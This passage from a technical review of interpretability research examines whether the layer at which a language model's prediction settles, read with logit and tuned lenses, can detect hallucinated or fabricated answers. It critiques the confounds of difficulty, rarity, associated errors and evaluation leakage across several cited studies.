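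Baldock and colleagues call the exceptions "looks like a different class". When the network has not trained on these images, its predictions for them settle early and are nearly always wrong. Birds in flight against a blue background, for example, look like aeroplanes. Predictions settle late for two other groups. The first contains unclear photographs and rare types within a class, so rarity and difficulty go together here too. The second contains images that resemble two classes, such as ostriches. For 100 images from this second group, the neighbours at a middle layer gave the right label for 98%, while the full network was right for 25%. However, those 100 images were selected using their true labels, so the same correction could not be applied to a new picture.

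Prediction depth also differs from how difficult people find an image. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two on CIFAR10, measuring human difficulty by disagreement among about 50 annotators per image. The network's predictions settled late for some images that people find easy, including aeroplanes whose contrails it apparently mistook for parts of a bird. They settled early and correctly for some images that people find hard, because the training set contained very similar ones. For a truck without its cab, the prediction settled very early on the wrong class, ship. These hand-picked cases show that such mismatches occur, but not how common they are.

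### Settling and learning in language models

Baldock and colleagues expected their results to hold for tasks other than image classification but left the test to others. Belrose and colleagues carried it out on Pythia 12B, a language model with 143 evenly spaced saved copies from its training. For each multiple-choice item, they compared the settling layer in the finished model with the training step after which the model's top choice no longer changed. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they report, though its size varied widely. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them. Five of the tasks give an idea of the range:

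| Task | Correlation with tuned lens | Correlation with logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| LogiQA (logic exams) | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

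Even the highest of these correlations explains less than half the variation in rank. On QNLI, the relationship is positive under one lens and negative under the other.

The LogiQA row raises doubts about what the correlation means. Random guessing among its four options would score 25%, so the model had learned almost nothing about which answers were right. Yet items whose top choice took longer to stabilise in training still tended to settle in later layers. This is possible because both measures record when a choice stops changing, one over training steps and the other over layers, and neither uses the correct answer. A near-tie between two options could delay both, since a small change from another layer or further training would be enough to reverse their order. Baldock and colleagues found smaller leads for late-settling images, which fits this account. If it is right, much of what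 late settling indicates would already be visible in the model's final probabilities, without any lens.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested whether depth adds information to the final probabilities, using human reading time as their measure of difficulty. People read a word more slowly the higher its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the preceding text. Riccio and Maturo took about 82,000 words from eight collections of English reading data and used the tuned lens to obtain each word's surprisal $s_i$ after every layer $i$ of ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. They then computed the average depth at which the surprisal changed:

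$$D = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

Here $v_i$ is the midpoint of the step from layer $i-1$ to layer $i$, as a fraction of the network's depth. In a four-layer model, a word whose surprisal is 10, 6, 3, 2, 2 from input to output has a $D$ of 0.28. If the surprisal is instead 10, 10, 8, 4, 2, $D$ is 0.63, although the final surprisal is the same.

People read words with a high $D$ more slowly than equally surprising words with a low $D$. The effect was small. Adding $D$ improved the prediction of reading times about a third as much as adding the entropy of the model's final prediction. The gain also varied between collections, and when Riccio and Maturo treated the eight collections as a sample of all possible collections, they could not distinguish the average gain from zero. The real $D$ did better than a version computed from shuffled layers in seven of the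 eight collections, so the order of the layers seems to carry some information. They also cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, in which the layer where a model settles on an answer helped to predict how long people take over recall and reasoning tasks, beyond what the model's final layer could predict.

The depth at which predictions settle therefore seems to track some difficulty for people that the final probabilities don't reflect. However, the reading data concern the next word in a text, not a model's answer to a question. They also measure effort, which doesn't necessarily indicate error.

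### Questions that take several steps

If each step of reasoning has to wait for the result of the previous one, a three-step question should need later layers than a one-step question. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this effect with two datasets. MATH grades its mathematics problems by difficulty, and MQuAKE has questions that chain a known number of facts together. To find out how much a layer matters, they skipped it at earlier positions in the text and measured how much the computation at later positions changed. From the importance $e_l$ of each layer $l$ they calculated a "depth score", an average of the layer numbers weighted by importance:

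$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The value of $d$ did not rise with either the difficulty level in MATH or the number of facts in MQuAKE. It would have risen if harder problems relied more on later layers. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small shift could have gone undetected.

The depth score $d$ may behave differently from the layer at which an answer settles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the later half of the layers had little effect on subsequent positions but continued to adjust the prediction at the current one. A hard question could prolong this adjustment, making the answer settle later without changing $d$. The result may also be specific to how large language models learn. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems and found that the later steps of a calculation did use later layers, though they looked at only four examples.

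Whether the number of steps is a confounder depends on which of these possibilities holds. If a model uses no more layers for a three-step question than for a one-step question, the extra steps may produce more wrong answers but will not make those answers settle at a later layer. A detector could not then use the number of steps, although its designers might still worry about it.

### Computed and memorised answers

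Gao reports a difference in the opposite direction, with answers that a model can work out appearing at earlier layers than answers it has to remember. In the TruthfulQA results from *MechLens* for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the first token of the reference answer entered the logit lens's top ten at layer 22.1 on average for questions in the category "Logical Falsehood". For history, psychology and weather, the average was 28.0, with no variation. Gao describes this as a spectrum from computable to memorised knowledge.

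The lack of variation is a reason for caution. Gao's scoring rule also covers questions that the model gets wrong, and a category would score exactly 28.0 if its reference answers never appeared. That score may therefore mean only that the answers were not found, whereas 22.1 is mostly a measured depth. Gao also tracked only first tokens, so a category whose reference answers often begin with a common word such as "No" could seem to settle early regardless of the reasoning it required.

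Gao's results on the MMLU exam questions do not show the same pattern. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 99.1% of answers were late, compared with 98.0% in the humanities. If computable answers surfaced earlier, the first figure should be lower than the second, even though scientific subjects also involve a good deal of memorisation. The difference is small, and both figures have the same problem with answers that never appear.

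A better comparison would give both kinds of question the same answer. For example, "What is 23 minus 16?" and "On how many hills did ancient Rome stand?" both have the answer 7. If researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly and in the same format, any difference in the layer where the answer settles could not come from the answer's spelling or frequency.

### How options compete in multiple-choice questions

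When a multiple-choice prompt lists the candidate answers, the layer-by-layer predictions follow a distinct pattern. Gupta and colleagues gave four models questions from MMLU, with options A to D, and from tests of sentiment, entailment and paraphrase. Each question followed four worked examples. Under the tuned lens, the valid options rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, and the models chose between them in the later layers. On MMLU, the leading option in Pythia-6.9B kept switching from layer to layer, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On the sentiment test, "positive" led until the last layer on average.

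An intervention that does not use a lens also supports the division into two phases. Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the answer position while a model processed a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the letters after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. In three of the four models, this switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options highest. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the transition too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top sentiment labels in the middle layers.

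On MMLU every answer is a single common letter, so the switching cannot come from long or rare answer tokens. It seems to come from choosing between listed options, whatever the topic. But Gupta and colleagues plotted average ranks over many questions, so their plots do not show how often the leading option changes within one question, or whether it changes more often when the model ends up wrong.

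The default to "positive" could even reverse a detector's results. If it holds for most individual reviews, a negative review that the model labels correctly would settle only at the last layer, because "positive" leads until then, while a negative review that it mislabels as positive would settle early. A detector that flags late-settling answers would then flag the correct answers and miss the errors.

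### The trouble with using the model's own errors

To rule out difficulty as an explanation, researchers compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions. The error rate of the model under test is the riskiest measure of difficulty to control for, though it may seem the most relevant for a detector that works on that model. Matching questions by how often the model gets them wrong removes part of what the detector is meant to predict.

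*When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, uses a definition of this kind. For a task with $C$ classes on which the model's final accuracy is $a$, difficulty is

$$1 - \frac{a - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

The difficulty score is 0 when the model is always right and 1 when it does no better than guessing. On average, predictions settled later in harder tasks. But because the score measures errors, with an allowance for guessing, this result shows only that late settling is correlated with error, which supporters of either explanation would expect. The study's measure of ambiguity avoids this problem because it does not use the model's predictions. It divides an item's distance from the nearest item of another class by its distance from the nearest item of its own class. Items with a low ratio, which lie close to another class, had more changeable trajectories.

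Controlling for a model's own error rate can make a perfect detector of missing knowledge score no better than chance. Suppose a model has stored answers to 100 questions and no stored answers to another 100, and it gets 10% of the first group wrong and 90% of the second. A detector reads the trajectory at the end of the prompt and flags every question in the second group and none in the first. If the model answers each question once, the flagged questions account for about 90 of the 100 wrong answers and about 10 of the 100 right ones, and the AUROC is 0.90. If we compare only questions with the same error rate, the AUROC falls to 0.5, because the detector gives every question within a group the same score.

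A more finely graded score would do no better. The model computes the trajectory at the end of the prompt before it randomly samples an answer, so the trajectory is the same for every answer to a given question. Among questions with exactly the same error rate, no score from that position can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance on average. If a study of such questions still finds a signal, one possible reason is that its estimates of the error rate are imprecise.

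Controlling for error rate mistakes a consequence for a confounder. A confounder influences both variables, as age influences both shoe size and reading ability. Here the missing knowledge causes the high error rate, so holding the error rate constant also holds much of the missing knowledge constant. Prediction depth is also unsuitable as a control because it is the quantity being tested.

The number of steps in a question does not depend on the model's errors, so it is a safer control. The share of *other* models that fail the question falls in between. Models trained on similar web text lack many of the same facts, so this measure partly reflects missing knowledge, but not the gaps specific to one model. Ignoring difficulty is also risky, because if the questions the model gets wrong have an extra step, a detector could score well by responding only to that step.

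## Right and wrong answers to the same fact

Suppose a model names Isaac Barrow's profession correctly with one wording of a question and incorrectly with another. Both answers involve the same subject, the same association in the training text and the same number of steps, so neither rarity nor extra steps can explain a difference between their trajectories. Jiang and colleagues built their study on pairs like this, so it tests the fabrication claim more directly than a comparison of famous and obscure subjects can.

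### One fact, several wordings

The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of subject-relation-answer triples such as (Isaac Barrow, field of work, mathematics). Jiang and colleagues wrote three or four templates for each of about 25 relations and filled in the subjects, which gave them more than 30,000 prompts that stop where the answer should begin. They also rewrote templates that left the relation unclear. For instance, they changed "plays as" to "plays in the position of" because a player's name followed by "plays as" could continue with something other than a position.

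Llama2-7B-chat completed every prompt by always choosing the top-ranked token, so random sampling could not cause differences between outputs. An output counted as right if the answer appeared in its first ten tokens. Jiang and colleagues selected the facts that the model got right with some wordings and wrong with others, and called the wrong outputs "known fact hallucinations".

This selection limits the study by leaving out facts that the model gets wrong with every wording, including those it never learned, where fabrication seems most likely. Most of the remaining errors are probably failures to retrieve a stored fact. Some could be fabrications, since a model can store Barrow's profession and still make up a different one when the wording changes. In other pairs, the right output may have been a lucky guess.

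For each pair, Jiang and colleagues followed three tokens at the last position of the prompt:

- the first token of the right answer, with the wording that worked
- the same token, with the wording that failed
- the first token of the wrong output, with the wording that failed

### Isaac Barrow under two lenses

In their worked example, the model completes "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it completes "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information". With the second prompt, the probability of "mathematics" stays low at every layer under both lenses, so there is no sign that the model retrieved the answer and then lost it.

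The wrong output, "not", appears at different depths under the two lenses. Under the logit lens, "mathematics" becomes probable well before the final layer with the first prompt, while "not" emerges almost at the final layer with the second. Under the tuned lens, "mathematics" rises at about the same depth, but "not" has a noticeable probability from the first layer onwards. The averages for each relation, described earlier, also show wrong outputs appearing late under the logit lens and early under the tuned lens, although the model's computation is the same.

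Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both readings. They propose that the model extracts a recalled answer around layer 20 and then stores it in a form the output matrix can decode. A wrong output, in their view, skips this step. The model carries it forward as a guess from the shallow layers, where only the tuned lens can detect it, and converts it to a decodable form just before the output.

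In the failing Barrow prompt, "not" may appear early simply because the prompt ends in "is". The vector at that position contains information about this word from the start, and a lens trained to match the model's final predictions can learn that "not" tends to follow "is". The tuned lens could then give "not" a fair probability at the first layer whoever the question was about. The word "of" is a much weaker cue for "mathematics". This is an inference, but researchers could test it by replacing Barrow with an invented name. If "not" were just as probable in the early layers, its early appearance would have little to do with a failure to recall Barrow's profession.

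### Answers that lead and then lose

A token can rank first even with a low probability, so Jiang and colleagues also counted how often each token reached the top ranks under the logit lens. For each relation, they took the highest frequency at any layer before the output, then averaged these values over the relations.

| Token followed | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wording that worked | 77.6% | 93.2% |
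| Right answer, wording that failed | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Wrong output, wording that failed | 68.0% | 92.7% |

They conclude that most of these errors occur because the model does not extract the right answer in the middle layers. However, the 31.3% of cases in which the right answer led at some point before another token replaced it are too many to ignore. In one example, the right answer was about as probable as in a successful recall until later layers suppressed it, and its probability under the tuned lens wavered. Such a trajectory is unstable because another token displaced a fact the model had stored. A detector that flags it would correctly identify the output as wrong, but the instability would not mean that the model lacked the knowledge.

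Since 77.6% is a peak, at most 77.6% of right answers ranked first at the last readout before the output. On average across relations, at least 22% of right answers therefore reached first place only at the output, as did at least 32% of wrong ones. A rule that flagged every answer that settled this late would flag at least a fifth of the right answers.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much the attention heads and MLPs promoted or suppressed each token. When recall succeeded, both promoted the right answer, especially around layer 20. When it failed, the MLPs in the last layers suppressed the right answer and promoted the wrong output. In a separate test on more than 200 pairs, they set the contributions of individual components to zero. Removing those at the subject's position affected wrong outputs much less than right ones. This weak dependence on the subject would be expected of a fabricated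 answer, but also of "not clear from the provided biographical information", which could follow almost any name.

### Evasive and irrelevant replies

Replies like the one about Barrow are common in the data. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 randomly chosen errors by hand and grouped them by the yearly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article.

| Page views in a year | Wrong entity | Uncertain reply | Irrelevant reply |
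|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 27 | 9 | 16 |
| Over 1 million | 28 | 9 | 14 |
| All | 109 | 38 | 57 |

Of these 204 outputs, 109 named a wrong entity and the other 95 were uncertain or irrelevant replies. Many of those 95 probably begin with common words such as "not", "a" or "the", which the tuned lens ranks high in early layers whether or not the model is about to make an error. These opening words may therefore explain some of the early visibility of wrong outputs. This too is an inference, since Jiang and colleagues did not publish separate curves for the three kinds of error. If the 109 outputs that named a wrong entity showed no early rise, the rise would be a sign of evasive replies rather than of false answers.

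A subject's popularity made little difference to the kind of error, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant correlation. Each row of the table contains about 50 errors, however, so it cannot show whether obscure subjects cause more errors. On that question, the paper's main text reports a weak correlation between low popularity and failed recall, but the appendix describes the same results as showing no significant relation. Neither statement affects the comparison within a pair, because the subject is the same.

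### A classifier trained on the curves

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the curves could identify wrong outputs automatically. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up its inputs with learned weights and compares the total with a threshold. Its inputs were the probabilities of the output's first token across the layers, so it did not need to know the right answer. Its accuracy was similar in four models:

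| Model | Both lenses | Tuned lens only | Logit lens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 87.9% | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 87.8% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.5% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.2% | 76.4% | 82.4% |

These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared with AUROCs. They also depend on the mix of right and wrong outputs, which Jiang and colleagues do not report. If 70% of the outputs were wrong, a classifier that labelled every output "wrong" would be 70% accurate.

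The classifier does well with either lens because it learns separate weights for each. It can learn that high probability in early layers suggests a wrong answer under the tuned lens, and that a rise in the last layers suggests one under the logit lens. A fixed rule such as "late means fabricated" can't adjust to the lens.

Jiang and colleagues also didn't use the main strength of the design in their evaluation. They shuffled all the curves and set aside 20% for testing, rather than testing whether the classifier could identify the wrong output in each pair. If a fact contributes four curves, about 99% of the test curves share a fact with at least one training curve, because the chance that the other three all land in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

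This overlap may matter less than it seems, because every selected fact has both right and wrong outputs, so recognising the fact does not reveal the label. A linear classifier with a few dozen inputs also cannot memorise thousands of facts. The shared templates are a bigger worry. If questions ending in "It is" often get evasive replies, while statements ending in "is in the field of" usually get the right noun, the classifier could score well by recognising the curves typical of each template. Testing it on relations and wordings absent from training would show how much it relies on the templates.

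Kirin's single-author preprint *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that leakage inflated its earlier results, because a random split had put related items in both the training and test data. The new version keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the split and also compares right and wrong answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin sampled several answers to each logic puzzle without changing the wording, then trained a probe on the model's internal vectors over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The sampled texts already differ by that point, so the vectors can differ too.

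In a test with 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. Neither the fact nor the wording can explain this, but the visible text can explain much of it. On a second set of puzzles, a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well at comparing answers to the same question. The result was inconclusive for school mathematics problems and for a second model. The probe read the vectors directly rather than layer-by-layer predictions, so its success is weak evidence on whether unstable predictions mark errors.

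### Wrong answers that state a false fact

When one of their four models continued a factual prompt incorrectly, Gupta and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5, judge whether the continuation stated a false fact. For a prompt about the capital of the United States, "New York" would count as a false fact, but "the best city in the world" would not. Gemini also marked where the false fact ended, because an incorrect answer can be shorter or longer than the correct one.

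They then used the tuned lens to follow the tokens of these false answers through the layers. As with correct answers, the second token of a two-token answer and the third token of a three-token answer appeared at earlier layers than the first token. But on average, the false answers did not need the extra layers that long correct answers need, about ten in Pythia-6.9B.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes less computation when the model recalls something other than the true answer. If so, a long false name could appear at an earlier layer than a long correct one, and a detector that treats lateness as a warning sign would be more likely to flag the correct name. But the gap between short and long answers could have closed for other reasons. Short false answers may have appeared later, rather than long ones earlier, perhaps because the models' errors concerned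 rarer facts. Or long false answers may tend to begin with familiar tokens, such as the "New" in "New York".

The comparison cannot settle this, because the correct and false answers came from questions about different facts. Gupta and colleagues did, however, exclude the evasive replies that complicate Jiang and colleagues' results.

### Rewording and translation in later studies

Facts that a model gets both right and wrong are easy to find. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions, which had been checked for changes in meaning, and avoided random sampling. For about 30% of the TruthfulQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B's answers fell into more than one of three categories: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last category can be large. On questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, GPT-3.5 answered 39.5%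 incorrectly and did not attempt 51.3%. Researchers who collect pairs of right and wrong answers this way, and count every reply without the right answer as an error, would mix false answers with refusals, as in the Barrow example.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that preserve a question's meaning but make other models fail. After one such paraphrase, Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer to 37% of the PopQA questions that it had previously answered correctly, and GPT-5 to 8%. For three failures, they used a logit-lens readout to compare the first tokens of the right and wrong answers at each layer:

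$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{right}) - \log p_\ell(\text{wrong})$$

A positive $\Delta_\ell$ means that the right token is ahead. Two of the failures were on paraphrases of the same question, which the model answered with "film" and "English" instead of "Greek". In the third, it answered "unknown" instead of "Spanish". In each case, the values of $\Delta_\ell$ for the original question and its paraphrase were similar in the early and middle layers, then diverged in the later ones.

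Yu and colleagues describe this as a late shift in the model's preference and do not claim that it causes the failures. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern. The logit lens may also show little difference in the early layers even if one exists, as it did with Jiang and colleagues' wrong outputs. Applying a tuned lens to these three failures would test whether the divergence begins late.

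Translation is another way to ask for the same fact in different words. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama2-7B and BLOOM-560M for the same facts in several languages and examined those that the models got right in English but wrong in another language. In their main example, they asked Llama2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens shows "Ottawa" among the model's predictions in the middle layers, but the model outputs the Chinese word for Toronto.

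On average, the right answer rose in the rankings in the middle layers even when the final output was wrong, much as it did when the model answered correctly. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the last few layers, where the model converts the answer into the language of the question. As further evidence, they found that replacing these layers' computations with a linear shortcut improved both accuracy and consistency between languages. *PolyFact* (2026) describes the same failure in another multilingual model, where the English form of the right answer ranked high in later layers but the form in the requested language stayed low.

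It is less clear how many errors fit this description. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), another study of multilingual recall, the right English answer ranked first at layer 20 in 12% of the cases where the final answer was wrong (225 of 1,877) and 55% of the cases where the final answer was right (279 of 508). These percentages may be too high for that layer, because the study counted any token that formed part of the right answer as a match. The right answer may rank first at other layers in some of the remaining cases.

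Correct answers in languages other than English go through a similar conversion. In Wang and colleagues' averages for Llama2, the English form of a correct answer began to fall in rank around layer 28 of 32, while the form in the requested language kept rising. If the English form had been ranked first, the top-ranked token would change near the end even though both words mean the same thing. A detector that counts such changes could therefore rate a correct answer in Chinese as less stable than the same answer in English.

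## Wrong answers produced by the same process as correct recall

A model can retrieve a stored link and still be wrong, because the question was about a different link. Barack Obama and Chicago appear together in a great deal of text, since he taught law and began his political career there. A model that has learned this link may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". By contrast, a model that has never read about Brenda Johnston may say she was born in "Portland", but it would have little reason to answer differently if her name were Brenda Thompson.

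Both examples come from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* An *associated error*, such as Chicago, depends on a strong learned link between the answer and the subject. An *unassociated error*, such as Portland, does not. (The paper's illustration also has Obama studying in Chicago, which it counts as correct. He took his degrees in New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so this looks like another associated error.)

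Only the Portland answer is a fabrication in the narrow sense, because the model has stored nothing that connects Portland with Brenda Johnston. If associated errors go through the same steps as correct recall, even a perfect fabrication detector will classify them as correct.

### Blocking the subject

Cheang and colleagues turned Wikidata facts about people into prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The prompts covered four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They did not cover birthplaces, despite the Obama example. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 were given the same 12,293 prompts, and the top-ranked token was always taken.

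To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens, so that later positions could not read anything about the person. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the normal prediction $p$ and the blocked prediction $p'$. A large divergence means that the prediction depended on the subject. Their threshold was the average divergence over the set $C$ of correct answers, so a wrong answer $i$ counts as associated if

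$$\text{JSD}(p_i, p'_i) > \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\text{JSD}(p_c, p'_c)$$

| Outcome | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3,506 (28.5%) | 3,354 (27.3%) |
| Associated error | 1,406 (11.4%) | 1,284 (10.4%) |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 (60.0%) | 7,655 (62.3%) |

About one in six of Llama's errors were associated, and about one in seven of Mistral's. These shares depend on a strict threshold. If four correct answers had divergences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.5. A wrong answer at 0.45 would then count as unassociated, even though it depends on the subject more than the correct answers at 0.2 and 0.4 do. The unassociated group therefore probably includes some errors that draw on a stored link.

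### Detection scores for the two kinds of error

Inside the models, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. Cheang and colleagues compared the vectors at the last position of the prompt using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama's early layers, similarity was about 0.9 within each of the three groups (correct answers, associated errors and unassociated errors). By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Unassociated errors probably stayed more alike because a model with little information about the person produces a vector that mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which is the same for everyone.

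They then tested five signals as detectors. For each kind of error, they used 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers for training and 200 of each for testing. The table below gives the AUROC of each signal. The first three are internal and need a trained probe, and the last two are single numbers.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
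| Vectors at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

(The paper's appendix gives different Mistral figures for the subject's vectors and for page views, but the same overall pattern.)

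Every signal does well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Page views, in the last row, reflect how famous the person is and require no access to the model. For unassociated errors in Llama, they score 0.87, not far below the best probe's 0.93. Their score on a mixture of errors is the average of their scores on the two kinds, weighted by the share of each. At Llama's shares, that is 0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.48, or about 0.81. A trajectory detector with an AUROC of 0.81 on these questions would therefore be no better than page views.

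### What a familiarity detector catches

Cheang and colleagues also divided the subjects into three groups by page views. The figures for Llama's least and most popular groups are:

| Outcome | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |
| Associated share of all errors | 1 in 95 (about 1%) | 14 in 48 (about 29%) |

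The last row follows from the others. Errors become rarer as subjects become more popular, but a much larger share of them are associated.

Suppose a detector responds only to familiarity, flagging every answer about the least popular subjects and none about the most popular. Given 100 questions from each group, it flags 95 of the 143 wrong answers and 5 of the 57 right ones, for an AUROC of 0.79. It catches only one of the 15 associated errors and misses all 48 errors about popular subjects, even though its AUROC makes it look like a useful hallucination detector. The AUROC would be lower if users mostly asked about well-known people, because the detector would rarely flag anything.

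The 34% of answers that are unassociated errors about popular subjects would be a good test of whether instability marks fabrication or only obscure subjects. They are less useful for separating fabrication from the rarity of the fact, because a fact about a popular subject can still be rare, such as the name of a celebrity's father.

### Famous answers and linked answers

A model may give a wrong answer because that answer is strongly linked to the subject or just because it is famous. For example, when asked who directed an obscure film, a model might name the film's producer or a well-known director. If that director has no connection with the film, the answer is a fabrication, even if the model has learned the name well.

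The data in *Popular but Wrong* help separate these cases. Ni and colleagues found that link frequency was the best overall predictor of accuracy, but it mattered more for some of the three kinds of question than for others. The table gives the range of partial correlations with accuracy across the models they tested, each holding the other two measures constant.

| Questions | Articles mentioning both | Popularity of question entity | Popularity of right answer |
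|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of films (6 models) | 0.08 to 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.32 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Performers of songs (6 models) | 0.21 to 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| Birthplaces of basketball players (3 models) | 0.07 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.32 |

The link between the two entities was the best predictor for songs in all six models and for films in four. For birthplaces, the popularity of the right answer was the best predictor in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Guessing would produce this result, because a model that always names a big city will be right about players who come from one. ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces are also consistent with guessing, since only 13% of them were distinct cities, whereas 79% of its wrong film directors were distinct people.

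Ni and colleagues then compared each wrong answer with the right one. In the five models other than ChatGPT, the wrong answer was the more popular of the two in 48% to 64% of errors about films, 44% to 60% about songs, and 69% to 79% about birthplaces. If the wrong answers were drawn at random from the right answers to other questions, the figure would be a little under half. The results for films and songs are therefore weak evidence that models tend to give famous names when they are wrong, while the results for birthplaces are much better evidence. In ChatGPT's errors about films, the wrong director was typically less popular than the right one, appearing in a median of 5 language versions of Wikipedia against 21.

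Wrong answers with a stronger link to the question than the right answer, as in the Obama example, were less common. In the same five models, the wrong answer shared more articles with the question's entity than the right answer did for 5% to 10% of errors about films, 9% to 16% about songs, and 33% to 47% about birthplaces. In four of the six models, at least half of the wrong directors shared no article with the film. By this measure, most errors about films look like fabrications. However, the count of shared articles is only a proxy, because Ni and colleagues could not inspect the models' training text.

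Common tokens tend to lead in early layers, so a famous answer unconnected to the subject might settle early even when the model recalls nothing about it. An early, steady trajectory could therefore accompany a fabrication as well as an associated error.

### Was the right answer available?

We can't tell from an associated error whether the model also knew the right answer. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead classified errors by whether the model knew it. They gave about 80,000 factual prompts to Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, then applied the logit lens to what the MLPs added at the subject's last token.

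They called a mistake an *extraction error* if the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer. In their account, the model had retrieved the right answer among the subject's attributes, but attention heads in the upper layers failed to select it. If the right answer never ranked that high, they called the mistake an *enrichment error*, which they attributed to the early layers not supplying enough knowledge about the subject.

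| Model | Wrong answers | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

These categories do not match those of Cheang and colleagues. A model that answers "Chicago" makes an extraction error if it also retrieved "Honolulu", and an enrichment error if it didn't. In both cases, the answer depends on Chicago's link with Obama. Yu and colleagues also estimated how strongly the subject is associated with each answer, using the vectors that represent them at the model's input. The wrong answer had a stronger association than the right one in both extraction errors (1.69 against 1.17) and enrichment errors (0.81 against 0.47). A model can therefore lack knowledge of the right answer and also have a competing link to a wrong one.

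*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) attributes errors mainly to the relative strength of competing associations. It argues that rarity alone cannot explain why a model answers simple component questions correctly but picks the wrong entity in a longer prompt.

The share of extraction errors may be too high, because the right answer gets a chance to pass the 1% test at every layer. If its rank were random and independent at each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would pass at least once 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Ranks at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real rate for irrelevant tokens could be much lower, but Yu and colleagues do not report it. They also describe the models as less certain when they make enrichment errors, but in their results table those errors have the lower entropy (4.54 against 4.76), which means more certainty.

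Ruscio and Thompson (2026) ran a stricter test in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They checked whether the right answer's first token, in the middle layers at the end of the prompt, scored higher than up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. This rules out tokens that rank high only because they are cities or surnames. They used three readouts: the logit lens, a learned correction similar to the tuned lens, and a trained probe. A second probe, trained on random labels, served as a control. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, a substantial fraction of failures passed the test under all three readouts.

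They also edited the vector at the final layer to give the right token as much support as it typically has in a successful answer. In most of the models they studied, this made the right token the top prediction in more than half of the failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, though, so a readable first token does not show that the model could have produced the whole answer.

### Recall or truth?

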